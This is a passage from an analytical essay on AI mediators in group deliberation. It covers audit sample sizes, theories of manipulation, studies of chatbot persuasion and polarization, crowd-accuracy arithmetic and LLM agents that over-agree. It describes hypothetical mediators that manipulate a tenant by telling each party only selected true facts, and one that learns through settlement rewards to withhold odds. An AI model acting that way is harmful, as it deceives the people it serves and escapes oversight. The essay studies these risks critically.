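If the share that groups give a charity has a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a five-point shift requires 144 groups with the mediator and 144 without. Detecting a two-point shift requires 900 of each. The charity experiment had about 75 rounds per condition for any one charity, so it could have missed shifts this small. A council running one assembly could not detect them, so developers or a regulator would have to do most of this testing before a mediator goes into use.

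Even a well-run audit can't treat every difference from an unmediated group as steering. If a mediator encourages a quiet member to share an important fact and the others change their minds, the change comes from what that member said. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* similarly argues that a developer that rewarded a chatbot for leaving people's views unchanged might discourage it from giving them accurate information.

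DeliberationBench compares a chatbot's influence with the changes of opinion in deliberative polls. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx used it with 4,088 Americans, who discussed 65 policy proposals with six models, and found that the models influenced them substantially. Each conversation was between one person and one chatbot, and the test is only as good as the polls it uses for comparison. For a group mediator, transcripts can provide some evidence of whether the mediator steered the group. A group that changes its decision after a member supplies a new fact has probably learned something, but if it does so after the mediator repeats a number and nobody gives a new reason, the mediator may well have steered it.

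## When moving people toward agreement is manipulation

A mediator can steer a group by accident, but someone can also design one to bring people closer by choosing what each of them hears. Suppose the tenant and the landlord disagree about £300 for a stained carpet, tenants win 80% of disputes in which neither side can prove when the damage happened, and a ruling takes three months. An AI mediator talks to each party in private. It tells the landlord about the 80%, but tells the tenant only about the three months and that some tenants get nothing. They agree to take £150 each. Everything the mediator said was true, but the tenant has unknowingly given up a claim worth about £240 (80% of £300).

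### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers generally place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

One view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a moderate version, in which an influence is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case, but the carpet dispute isn't, because the tenant thought about the wait, the risk and the money, and drew a sensible conclusion. So under a strict version of this view, the mediator didn't manipulate the tenant. Under Sunstein's version it might have, but only if "sufficiently" covers how good the tenant's information was as well as how carefully the tenant thought about it.

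The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks manipulation is more like trickery. A manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that are faulty by the manipulator's own standards. This includes lying and making true statements meant to leave a false impression. The mediator manipulated the tenant, who came away overestimating the chance of a loss, but not the landlord, whose idea of the odds became more accurate. The same policy can therefore be manipulation for one party and honest advice for the other. Noggle's account still needs a way to decide which omissions matter, since every mediator leaves something out. We could reasonably say that an omission matters if the missing fact would have changed the person's decision, as the 80% probably would have.

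Other philosophers emphasise pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, guilt or making it awkward to refuse. Marcia Baron counts this as one form of manipulation, along with deception and playing on people's emotions. The mediator did not pressure the tenant in this way, but it would have if it had added that the landlord had already agreed and only the tenant was holding things up, even if that was true.

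Moti Gorin argues that people can manipulate others even by giving them good reasons, if they choose the reasons only for their effect. The mediator treated both parties this way. It told the landlord the odds because they would help produce a settlement. If tenants had won only 20% of such cases, it would have told the tenant and kept the figure from the landlord. Gorin's idea probably comes closest to explaining what is wrong with this mediator, but it seems too broad. A barrister also chooses arguments for their effect, and few people would call that manipulation. The court knows what a barrister is there to do, and it hears another barrister on the other side.

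The comparison suggests asking whether an AI mediator disclosed its aim, and whether what it said was true and balanced. One can also ask whether people would endorse the change in their views if they knew how it came about. How much the answers matter depends partly on how persuasive these systems are.

### What persuasive chatbots can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, a model tried to persuade someone to agree with a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

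Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open-source models. The Habermas Machine also uses a reward model to choose among drafts, but its model predicts which draft people will prefer. A company with records of people's opinions before and after each session could retrain that model to predict which draft would change their opinions the most, and participants couldn't tell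 from their screens that it had done so.

Of the chatbots' 466,769 factual claims, 81% were accurate. But the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people who started out opposed by 26.5 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real evidence. David Rand, one of the researchers, makes the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out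 of good ones.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to chat with a model that backed one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 US presidential campaign or the 2025 election campaigns in Canada and Poland. The conversations had only three to five rounds, but they changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. According to Nature Asia (2025), models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. A mediator with the same instruction could therefore still mislead one side more than the other.

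In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

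The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

It isn't clear whether persuading people with a large number of facts bypasses their judgement. Each new fact may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases people are responding to reasons. But they may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing what is on it. The experiments can't separate these explanations. They do show that people are poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation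 had almost no relationship (r = 0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about people's opinions, but a decision, such as signing a petition or a settlement, can outlast the opinion behind it. In the canvassing experiment, AI got people to give about 15p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It also found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. An audit that checked only whether a mediator changed people's opinions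 could therefore miss its effect on what they signed.

### A chatbot that argued for the middle

Those chatbots promoted one side. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, used the same kind of technology to bring two sides closer. In December 2024, 811 Americans gave their views on US support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, from ending it to doing whatever it took for Ukraine to win. The midpoint was to keep support at its current level, and the sample excluded people who already held that view. About half of the participants then chatted with GPT-4o, which had six minutes to persuade them to choose the midpoint.

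The instructions listed different fact-checked arguments to use with each side. For people who wanted less aid, the list included "We don't pay all that much", because the aid came to about 0.35% of a year's GDP. For people who wanted more, it included "We pay a lot", because the total had reached about $175 billion. Opponents of aid could hear that withdrawing it would encourage further Russian attacks, while supporters could hear that increasing it risked a wider war. The mediator in the carpet dispute did something very similar.

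About a third (32.8%) of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot moved toward the midpoint, compared with 9.1% of those who talked to a second chatbot. Their average distance from the midpoint also fell by 0.39 steps more than the comparison group's. A month later, a survey disguised as an unrelated study still found a significant effect, though Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025) describe it as weaker in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*. People in the persuasion group reported understanding their opponents better than the comparison group did, but didn't feel any warmer toward them.

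The comparison may overstate the chatbot's effectiveness. Walter describes the second chatbot as neutral, but its instructions were to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. It may have held back some people who would have moderated their views after an ordinary conversation.

The midpoint isn't neutral either, though Walter calls it a natural reference point. It keeps aid at its current level, which is a policy with supporters and opponents. If Congress had doubled the aid a month earlier, the same instructions would have pushed people toward twice as much aid. A mediator that aims for the middle of a scale gives whoever writes the scale a great deal of power.

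In a second experiment, on immigration, some people talked with the chatbot, others talked with a human who could earn $1 for moving them toward the middle, and a third group only read the arguments for both sides. The readers moved 0.24 steps toward the midpoint and the chatbot's users moved 0.14, though the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no untreated group, and the readers came away feeling that they understood their opponents less well. The result still suggests that a designer who wants people to moderate their views should first try showing everyone the arguments for both sides. It doesn't show that text works as well as conversation in general, since conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message in the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

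Other chatbots have had similar effects. Hruschka and Appel (2026) also report that brief conversations reduced polarization, in two experiments with 1,035 Americans.

### Changing feelings and swapping sides

Kim and colleagues had a chatbot pose as a partisan, and it narrowed the gap between how warmly participants felt toward their own party and toward the other. Compared with an apparent ally who agreed with participants, an apparent opponent who agreed made them 4.3 points warmer toward the other party, and an apparent ally who disagreed made them 2.3 points cooler toward their own. A mediator judged by that gap would get credit for either change.

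The changes in warmth faded within a month, but people who had talked with the disagreeing ally still thought their own party's members were 3.9 points further from their position on the issue, on a 100-point scale. Some people may benefit from knowing that their party contains dissenters, but researchers assigned the ally's opinion, so it isn't evidence of how many dissenters there are.

Participants were also less satisfied with both kinds of unexpected conversation and trusted AI less afterwards. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot mainly as a research tool, not a treatment, although they suggest that AI systems could reduce polarization by deliberately breaking partisan expectations. A public body that did this would change people's feelings for a few weeks but lose some of their trust.

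Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on topics such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, while 58 wrote an essay. Among those who argued with the chatbot, people who defended their own view softened more than people who argued against it, both in their feelings about opponents (d = 0.21) and in their positions (d = 0.20). An effect of 0.21 means that about 58% of those who defended their own view softened more than the typical person who argued against theirs. Research on classroom debates had suggested the opposite, that people soften more when they have to play devil's advocate.

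A likely reason is that the chatbot argued against what these people believed, whereas it defended what the devil's advocates already believed. If so, people can be influenced by the other side while arguing their own and hearing replies, as in an ordinary discussion.

The results were mixed. Among people who defended their own view, support for democratic norms fell compared with those who did so in an essay. The devil's advocates reported becoming slightly better at taking other people's perspectives in the two weeks after the first session. That second finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it's a reason not to judge a conversation only by how people feel when it ends.

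The table applies the three questions to each trial. The last column is a judgement, because the trials measured whether people changed, but not what they thought of the change once they knew its cause.

| Trial | Was the aim disclosed? | Was the content true and balanced? | Would people endorse the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, on Ukraine | Partly: the chatbot openly favoured the midpoint but didn't reveal its separate lists | Fact-checked, but selected to move each side one way | Some might, since the arguments were relevant to the decision |
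| Kim and colleagues | Not directly, though people may have guessed that the study concerned polarization | The party member was artificial, with an opinion assigned by researchers | Doubtful where people cooled toward their own party |
| Zhu and colleagues, arguing for one's own view | Only at the end: the invitation described data collection for AI training | The chatbot was one-sided, but the participant put the other side | More likely, because people could answer back |

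Researchers can be justified in hiding an experiment's purpose, because participants who know it may give the answers they think the researchers want, and a debriefing can later explain what happened. Neither justification applies to a council or an online marketplace that uses the same methods on the public, unless it also debriefs people and lets them reconsider.

### What disclosure can and can't do

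AI can still persuade people after its role or intent is disclosed. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their preferences. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Honest designers may therefore lose little by disclosing a mediator's aim. Anyone who hides it on the ground that disclosure would make the mediator ineffective needs evidence for that. But a notice of the aim on the first screen may also protect nobody. A customer who knows that a salesperson is on commission still can't tell which facts the salesperson left out.

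What the mediator discloses therefore matters. The tenant would learn very little from "I'm here to help you reach an agreement", but would ask what the landlord had heard after reading "I tell each of you only what makes a settlement more likely". A useful experiment would test whether people accept different terms when they see the second notice instead of the first.

### Balance between whom?

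In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two large 2025 studies, Argyle writes that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. One can check reliability claim by claim, but balance is harder to define because giving both sides equal space can make a weak case look as good as a strong one.

Walter's chatbot can be defended on the grounds that balance depends on everything a person has heard, not only on one conversation. A supporter of aid probably already knows the case for sending more, so hearing the case for less could give that person a fuller picture. This defence works for a mediator that fills gaps in what people know, but not if it stops as soon as the person reaches the middle.

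A practical check would be to let each side read what the mediator told the other. If the tenant read the landlord's conversation, they would see the 80%, and the two would probably no longer settle at £150. Walter's participants could have read both lists and still chosen the midpoint, because the aid can be both a small share of the American economy and a large sum in dollars. A mediator can't show one party what the other said in confidence, but it could show both parties everything it tells either of them about the law, the likely costs and the chances of winning.

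### Asking people afterwards

Asking people whether they endorse the change respects their judgement, but the mediator may have altered that judgement. If a chatbot persuades someone to support the current level of aid, they will probably be glad it did, because they now believe that level is right. People can even defend opinions they never held. In a Swedish experiment published in 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people gave to a survey on moral questions, and many participants then argued for the reversed answers.

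Rejection isn't conclusive either. A person might resent a mediator's hidden aim and still think, on reflection, that the arguments were good. That person has a complaint about how the mediator behaved but no reason to return to their old opinion.

The test is more informative if people get the missing facts before they answer. Someone could tell the tenant about the 80% and ask whether £150 still seems acceptable. Some tenants would say yes because they want the dispute to be over, and their informed agreement would be a much better reason to respect the settlement than a high satisfaction score. In a political trial, researchers could show participants the arguments the other side heard, wait a week and measure their positions again. If most people moved back toward their earlier positions, the original change must have depended largely on what they hadn't been told.

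This wouldn't undo all the effects of the first conversation. The tenant may still think of £150 as the normal figure because it came first. And if the settlement is already binding, finding out about the 80% only tells the tenant what they have lost. A mediator that deals with the parties separately should therefore provide the facts before they sign, or at least give them a few days to withdraw.

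### Human mediators also select and reframe

Defenders of AI mediators can reply that people do all this too. Human mediators soften insults, decide what to discuss first and, in private meetings, remind each side of the weaknesses in its case. A mediator who repeated everything to everyone would break confidences and probably make some disputes worse. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that much ordinary campaigning in politics is also selective or misleading, so AI persuasion should be compared with whatever it replaces. The human persuaders in Walter's immigration experiment, for example, were told not to reveal their aim.

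The reply shows that selection isn't always manipulation. Rephrasing "he's a liar" as "you remember it differently" removes the insult but keeps everything the other person needs to decide. The reply doesn't excuse the mediator in the carpet dispute, because a human mediator who concealed the 80% would also have wronged the tenant and broken the professional standard that parties should make informed choices.

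AI mediators also raise problems of scale. A human mediator who is too keen on settlements might affect a few dozen tenants a year. If one AI mediator led 10,000 tenants to accept £150 for claims worth £240, they would lose £900,000 between them, though each tenant would see only one reasonable-looking offer.

This could happen without anyone intending it. A company could train its mediator on past cases and reward it for settlements, and the system might learn to withhold the odds from tenants because disputes settle more often that way. Noggle's account of manipulation doesn't easily cover this case, because no one set out to give the tenant a false belief. Gorin's covers it more easily, since the system would be choosing facts for their effect rather than their relevance to the tenant's decision. The company would still be responsible for failing to check whether its mediator was doing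 this.

Who controls the mediator also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. If the model is a mediator, those companies also decide what counts as a reasonable compromise. The parties' relationship with an AI mediator is also less equal than it would be with a person. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* argues that chatbots shape what people come to want in a non-reciprocal way. A tenant might shame a human mediator into admitting that an offer is unfair, whereas a chatbot may apologise to that tenant and then make the same offer to the next one.

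AI mediators have the important advantage that they can keep complete records, while private meetings with a human mediator usually leave none. A regulator who suspected an AI mediator of misleading tenants could sample its conversations and check whether it told tenants about the 80% as often as it told landlords. Companies can also limit a mediator to short messages at human speed, the restriction that removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

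## Whether agreement makes group judgements more accurate

An AI mediator can keep its messages short, tell everyone the same true facts and still lead a group to agree on a wrong answer. In *Deliberation and disagreement* (2015), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the social scientist Scott Page argue that consensus is a good way to end a discussion when a group is solving a problem, but usually a poor one when the group is making a prediction.

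### Solving problems and making predictions

In *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, Estlund and Landemore (2018) use the film *12 Angry Men* as an example of problem solving. The jurors in a murder trial first lean toward convicting a young man. One juror then produces a copy of the supposedly unusual murder weapon, which he bought around the corner from the court. Another, who grew up in a violent neighbourhood, explains how people really use a switchblade. Each point is easy to recognise once someone has made it, and the jury unanimously acquits. Agreement of this sort can be a "marker" of truth because it signals that nobody has a better idea.

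Agreement is a sign that a group is right only if people agree because they can see that the answer is right. In *12 Angry Men*, one juror mainly wants to get to a baseball game, so his vote is little evidence of whether the defendant is guilty. Similarly, if people sign a mediator's draft because they are tired, their signatures are little evidence that the draft is right. Requiring discussion to continue until everyone agrees makes this worse, because each member can block a decision and the others have a reason to wear down anyone who does. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem by stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

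Nobody can check a prediction during the discussion. Suppose three people forecast what percentage of 16- and 17-year-olds will vote in the first election open to them. One reasons from turnout among people in their early twenties, another from Austria's experience and the third from mock elections in schools. After sharing their data and correcting one another's mistakes, they may still have three reasonable methods and three different forecasts. Landemore and Page recommend "positive dissensus", in which people keep their separate forecasts and the group combines them, for instance by averaging them.

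Most public decisions involve both problem solving and prediction. A council considering a road has to think of options and estimate how much damage each would do. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Landemore treats deliberation and majority rule as steps in a sequence, with the first suited to problem solving and the second to prediction. A mediator could follow this sequence by helping people agree on a list of options and then collecting their forecasts in private.

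Landemore's broader case for deliberation also relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Page. Under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual ones, because the best ones tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that the theorem has serious flaws, that Landemore misapplies it and that ability is indispensable. These criticisms are a problem for anyone who uses the theorem to defend democracy. But the distinction between problems and predictions requires only that people can recognise some answers as right when they see them.

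### The arithmetic of averages

The case for combining different forecasts starts from an identity. If q is the true value, s₁ to sₙ are the guesses and c is their average, then

(c − q)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − q)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

Page (2016) states the identity as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". Average Error is the average squared error of the individuals, and Diversity is the variance of their guesses. The proof
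 splits each person's error into (sᵢ − c) + (c − q), where sᵢ is the person's guess, c is the group's average guess and q is the true value, then squares this sum and averages it over the group. The cross term disappears because the differences between the guesses and their average add up to zero.

Suppose the three forecasts are 10%, 20% and 60%, and turnout is 34%. The average forecast is 30%, so the group's squared error is (34 − 30)² = 16. The individuals' squared errors are 576, 196 and 676, which average 482.7. The variance of the forecasts is 466.7, and 482.7 − 466.7 = 16. The group does far better than its members because two of them guessed too low and one too high.

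A mediator can reduce the variance without increasing the group's error, as the other rows in this table show.

| Forecasts | Average | Individuals' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 482.7 | 466.7 | 16 |
| All three move to 30 | 30 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| All three move to 20 | 20 | 196 | 0 | 196 |
| All three move to 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
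| 5, 15, 70 | 30 | 832.7 | 816.7 | 16 |

If a mediator moves everyone to 30, the group's error stays at 16 and each member becomes more accurate. If it moves everyone to 20, the group's error rises to 196, even though 20 was the best of the three original forecasts. In the last row, people disagree more than at the start, but the group's error doesn't change because their average individual error grows by the same amount. So the identity doesn't show that disagreement makes groups accurate, and when people converge, the group's accuracy depends on the forecast they converge on.

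Even converging on 30 loses information. When forecasts run from 10 to 60, a council can see that turnout is hard to predict, whereas three forecasts of 30 look like strong evidence for a figure that is slightly wrong. And if the person who said 10 later discovers a mistake in the data, the group can correct that forecast only if someone has kept a record of it. A mediator could avoid this loss by saving everyone's first answers.

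### Seeing other people's guesses

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people learn one another's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for being close to the truth. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing.

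When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates became much more similar, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The estimates also shifted so that the true value lay nearer the edge of the group's estimates, and the students became more confident.

The paper's title overstates this result. The group's average improved slightly, especially when students saw the average. By the identity, if variance falls and the group's error doesn't rise, individual estimates must have moved closer to the truth on average. The harm was to the range of estimates and to people's sense of how much they knew.

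The experiment also shows that an average can be misleading. The correct number of murders was 198, but the plain average of the first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of very large guesses, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean to measure the groups' accuracy, but showed students the plain average, which is easier to understand. A mediator that reports a group's plain average could therefore pull people toward a number that hardly anyone had guessed.

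*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 5,180 people at a live event answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. On the questions that people didn't discuss, answering a second time reduced the error by less than 3%, so the improvement came from the discussion.

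Here agreement within small groups made the crowd more accurate. Answers within each group became more alike, but the groups became more different from one another. Averaging answers from people in different groups produced 26% less error than averaging answers from several people in each group. The final private answers were also more accurate overall than the answers the groups had agreed on, although this varied by question. A good procedure for factual questions might therefore be to run many separate discussions, let people answer privately afterwards and average the results. But if one AI mediator gave every group the same hint, the groups' mistakes would no longer cancel out.

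In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, participants said they had reached their answers mostly by sharing arguments. This fits Mercier and Landemore's theory, in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, that people reason best when they produce and evaluate arguments together. But talking doesn't always improve accuracy more than exchanging numbers does. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) reanalysed earlier data and found that accuracy improved in 61% of trials where people exchanged only numbers and 55% where they talked. In the paper's own replication, the figures were 45% for exchanging numbers and 54% for talking. Only the 61% was clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

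Differences in who has influence and what people believe at the start may explain much of the conflict between studies. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, says that the accuracy of a crowd's average depends mainly on how centralised its network is, and Becker and Brackbill found that influence reliably improves estimates when everyone has a similar amount of it. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that giving one member extra influence can help when a few people guess far too high, as in the murder question, because that member probably isn't one of them. Equal influence works better when the guesses are spread evenly.

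The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues suggests that an AI mediator can affect who has influence just by repeating one person's number. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) contains a proof that, in its model, a group does best only if each member's influence is exactly proportional to their accuracy. A mediator rarely knows who is accurate, so it has little basis for choosing whose forecast to emphasise.

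### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can also agree too early because of how information is divided among their members. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of evidence against the suspect, but each knows a different one of the three pieces in the suspect's favour. Each person therefore sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, and starts out thinking the suspect is guilty. If they pooled what they knew, they would find three reasons to acquit and two to convict.

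Psychologists call this a hidden profile. A mediator that aimed for agreement would have nothing to do, because the three already agree. One that looked for common ground could do harm, because the only evidence all three share is against the suspect, and a summary of what "we all recognise" would leave out all the evidence that could have changed the verdict.

Groups without help do badly at hidden-profile tasks. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. One reason, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, is that people are more likely to mention and repeat facts that everyone already knows. The problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Zoom and its Discontents* describes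 research in which clinical teams were significantly more likely to misdiagnose cases that contained a hidden profile.

Experiments by Córdova and colleagues and by Alsobay and colleagues found that AI facilitators can help. In the hiring task, agreement and accuracy rose together, as one would expect if people agreed because they had seen the missing facts. A designer could encourage this by having the mediator ask each person privately, before any vote, what they know that the others may not.

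### Keeping rival hypotheses alive

Pooling everything people know isn't always best while they are still gathering evidence. In the 1950s, a large study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to introduce a model of how scientists can agree too soon.

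In Zollman's model, simulated scientists choose between two treatments. Each uses the one that currently looks better and shares the results with some of the others. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 60%. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment will cure fewer than half about 17% of the time. If everyone sees a few such trials at the start, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. If only a few colleagues see them, others keep testing the new treatment. In the simulations, communities that shared less information were slower to agree but more often right.

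Stubbornness had a similar effect, because scientists with strong initial beliefs kept testing their favourite treatment through a run of bad results. But when scientists were stubborn and shared little, they kept disagreeing and failed to settle on the better treatment. Zollman concluded that a community should aim for "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for the evidence to come in and then ends.

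Later work narrowed the claim. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that sharing less helped only when the problem was hard, for example because there were few scientists, the trials were small or the treatments differed only slightly. In easier cases, sharing everything was faster and about as reliable. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja found that the result also depends on other assumptions, such as how quickly scientists abandon a theory. The basic idea does have some experimental support. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* cites a laboratory study in which close communication at first helped groups solve a complex problem, but good solutions then spread so fast that people explored less.

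The model doesn't apply to a group that meets once and learns nothing new afterwards. It's more relevant to, say, ten districts trying different ways to organise social care. If an AI mediator got all ten to adopt the early favourite, nobody would find out whether another approach was better. The districts could still agree on how long to run the trials and how to compare them.

### AI agents that agree too often

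Some developers want AI agents to do the deliberating themselves. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether such agents reach agreement the way people do, using data from 100 online groups that had discussed a logic puzzle called the Wason task. People see four cards, showing for example E, K, 4 and 7, and say which ones they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4.

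Shao created one agent for each human participant, gave it that person's answer from before the discussion and let the agents talk. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in two modes, ordinary chat and reasoning. About a fifth of the people had never posted a message, which made the human groups look more divided than they were. In the 45 groups where everyone had taken part, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the chat groups and 96% of the reasoning groups. A second comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points, almost the same as in the first. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the results, but the planned comparison showed a larger gap.

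Shao also replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the agents couldn't rely on having seen the famous answer in training. The table gives the share of all 100 groups that agreed on a right or wrong answer. Its human figures include the silent members' last recorded answers, so they understate agreement among people who took part.

| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
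|---|---|---|
| People, original cards | 11% | 13% |
| Chat agents, original cards | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning agents, original cards | 84% | 12% |
| Chat agents, new cards | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning agents, new cards | 25% | 74% |

With both sets of cards, the reasoning agents almost always agreed with one another, but their shared answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong when the cards changed. Measuring only how often they agreed would have missed this change. With the original cards, letting the chat agents read one another's messages raised agreement on the right answer from 26% to 55% of groups, and agreement on a wrong answer from 5% to 32%.

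The agents replaced the people in this experiment, so it doesn't show what happens when an AI mediates between humans. But it matters for platforms like Habermolt, where agents deliberate on behalf of their users, and for developers who test a mediator on simulated people first. They could mistake the agents' readiness to agree for the mediator's skill. The size and even the direction of the error may depend on the topic. In a follow-up with 20 participants in a Japanese class, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents' views converged less than the people's had.

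### When there is no answer to check

Shao could separate right from wrong agreement because the puzzle has a solution. Nobody can do this for the question of whether it is fair to let 16-year-olds vote. Researchers can still measure how much people's views vary, but without a true value, they can't use the identity to tell whether a change in that variation brings people closer to the right answer. Averaging also loses its purpose. If two people think the voting age should be 16 and one thinks it should be 18, the average is about 16.7, but there is no reason to think their mistakes have cancelled out.

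Some philosophers think that moral questions have right answers. Estlund and Landemore point out that anyone who denies this completely must also deny that a society ought to be democratic. They may be right, but researchers have no agreed way to determine the right answer about, for example, the voting age, so they can't evaluate a mediator by counting how often its groups reach that answer.

Part of the evidence still applies to disputes over values. Such a dispute can contain a hidden profile, for instance if one member knows from experience what it's like to care for a parent at 16 and have no vote on social care. The others need to hear about that experience to take it into account, though they may weigh it differently. Lorenz and colleagues also suspect that people follow one another even more on questions without a right answer, where no fact can correct them. If so, growing confidence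 in a shared moral view would be weak evidence that the view is right. This problem is separate from Mill's worry that people forget their reasons.

In Fishkin's deliberative polls, participants give their final answers in confidence so that nobody feels pressure to conform. In Cato Unbound's *Dissensus on Consensus* (2009), Fishkin reports that opinions don't consistently move closer together, and he accepts either result. An AI mediator could likewise collect confidential answers on whether votes at 16 are fair, and separately collect forecasts of turnout before and after the discussion. Comparing the forecasts with turnout at the first election with votes at 16 would show whether the discussion had made them better or worse. If it made them worse, a council would have some reason to be wary of the mediator's influence on the fairness question as well.

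## Whether AI mediation makes opinion more alike across a society

A council can check whether a mediator influenced its own assembly, but not what the same mediator is doing in other towns. Suppose 1,000 groups discuss lowering the voting age to 16, each with a different human mediator who typically nudges the group's opinion about five points on a 100-point scale, some in favor and some against. If the nudges have no overall direction, they mostly cancel out, and average opinion across the groups shifts by only about 0.16 points (5 / √1,000). If one AI mediator leads all 1,000 groups and nudges each by a single point in the same direction, the average shifts by one point, about six times as far. Nobody in any group would notice, and if group averages varied as much as the charity shares in the earlier audit example, an auditor would need 3,600 groups with the mediator and 3,600 without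 it to detect the shift.

The fear is that AI mediation will cause homogenization, a loss of variety in many people's opinions or how they express them, beyond what shared reasons explain. The risk depends partly on whether different models lean in the same direction. Human mediators may also lean the same way, especially if they have similar training, but there are far more of them than there are widely used language models.

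### Edits that lean the same way

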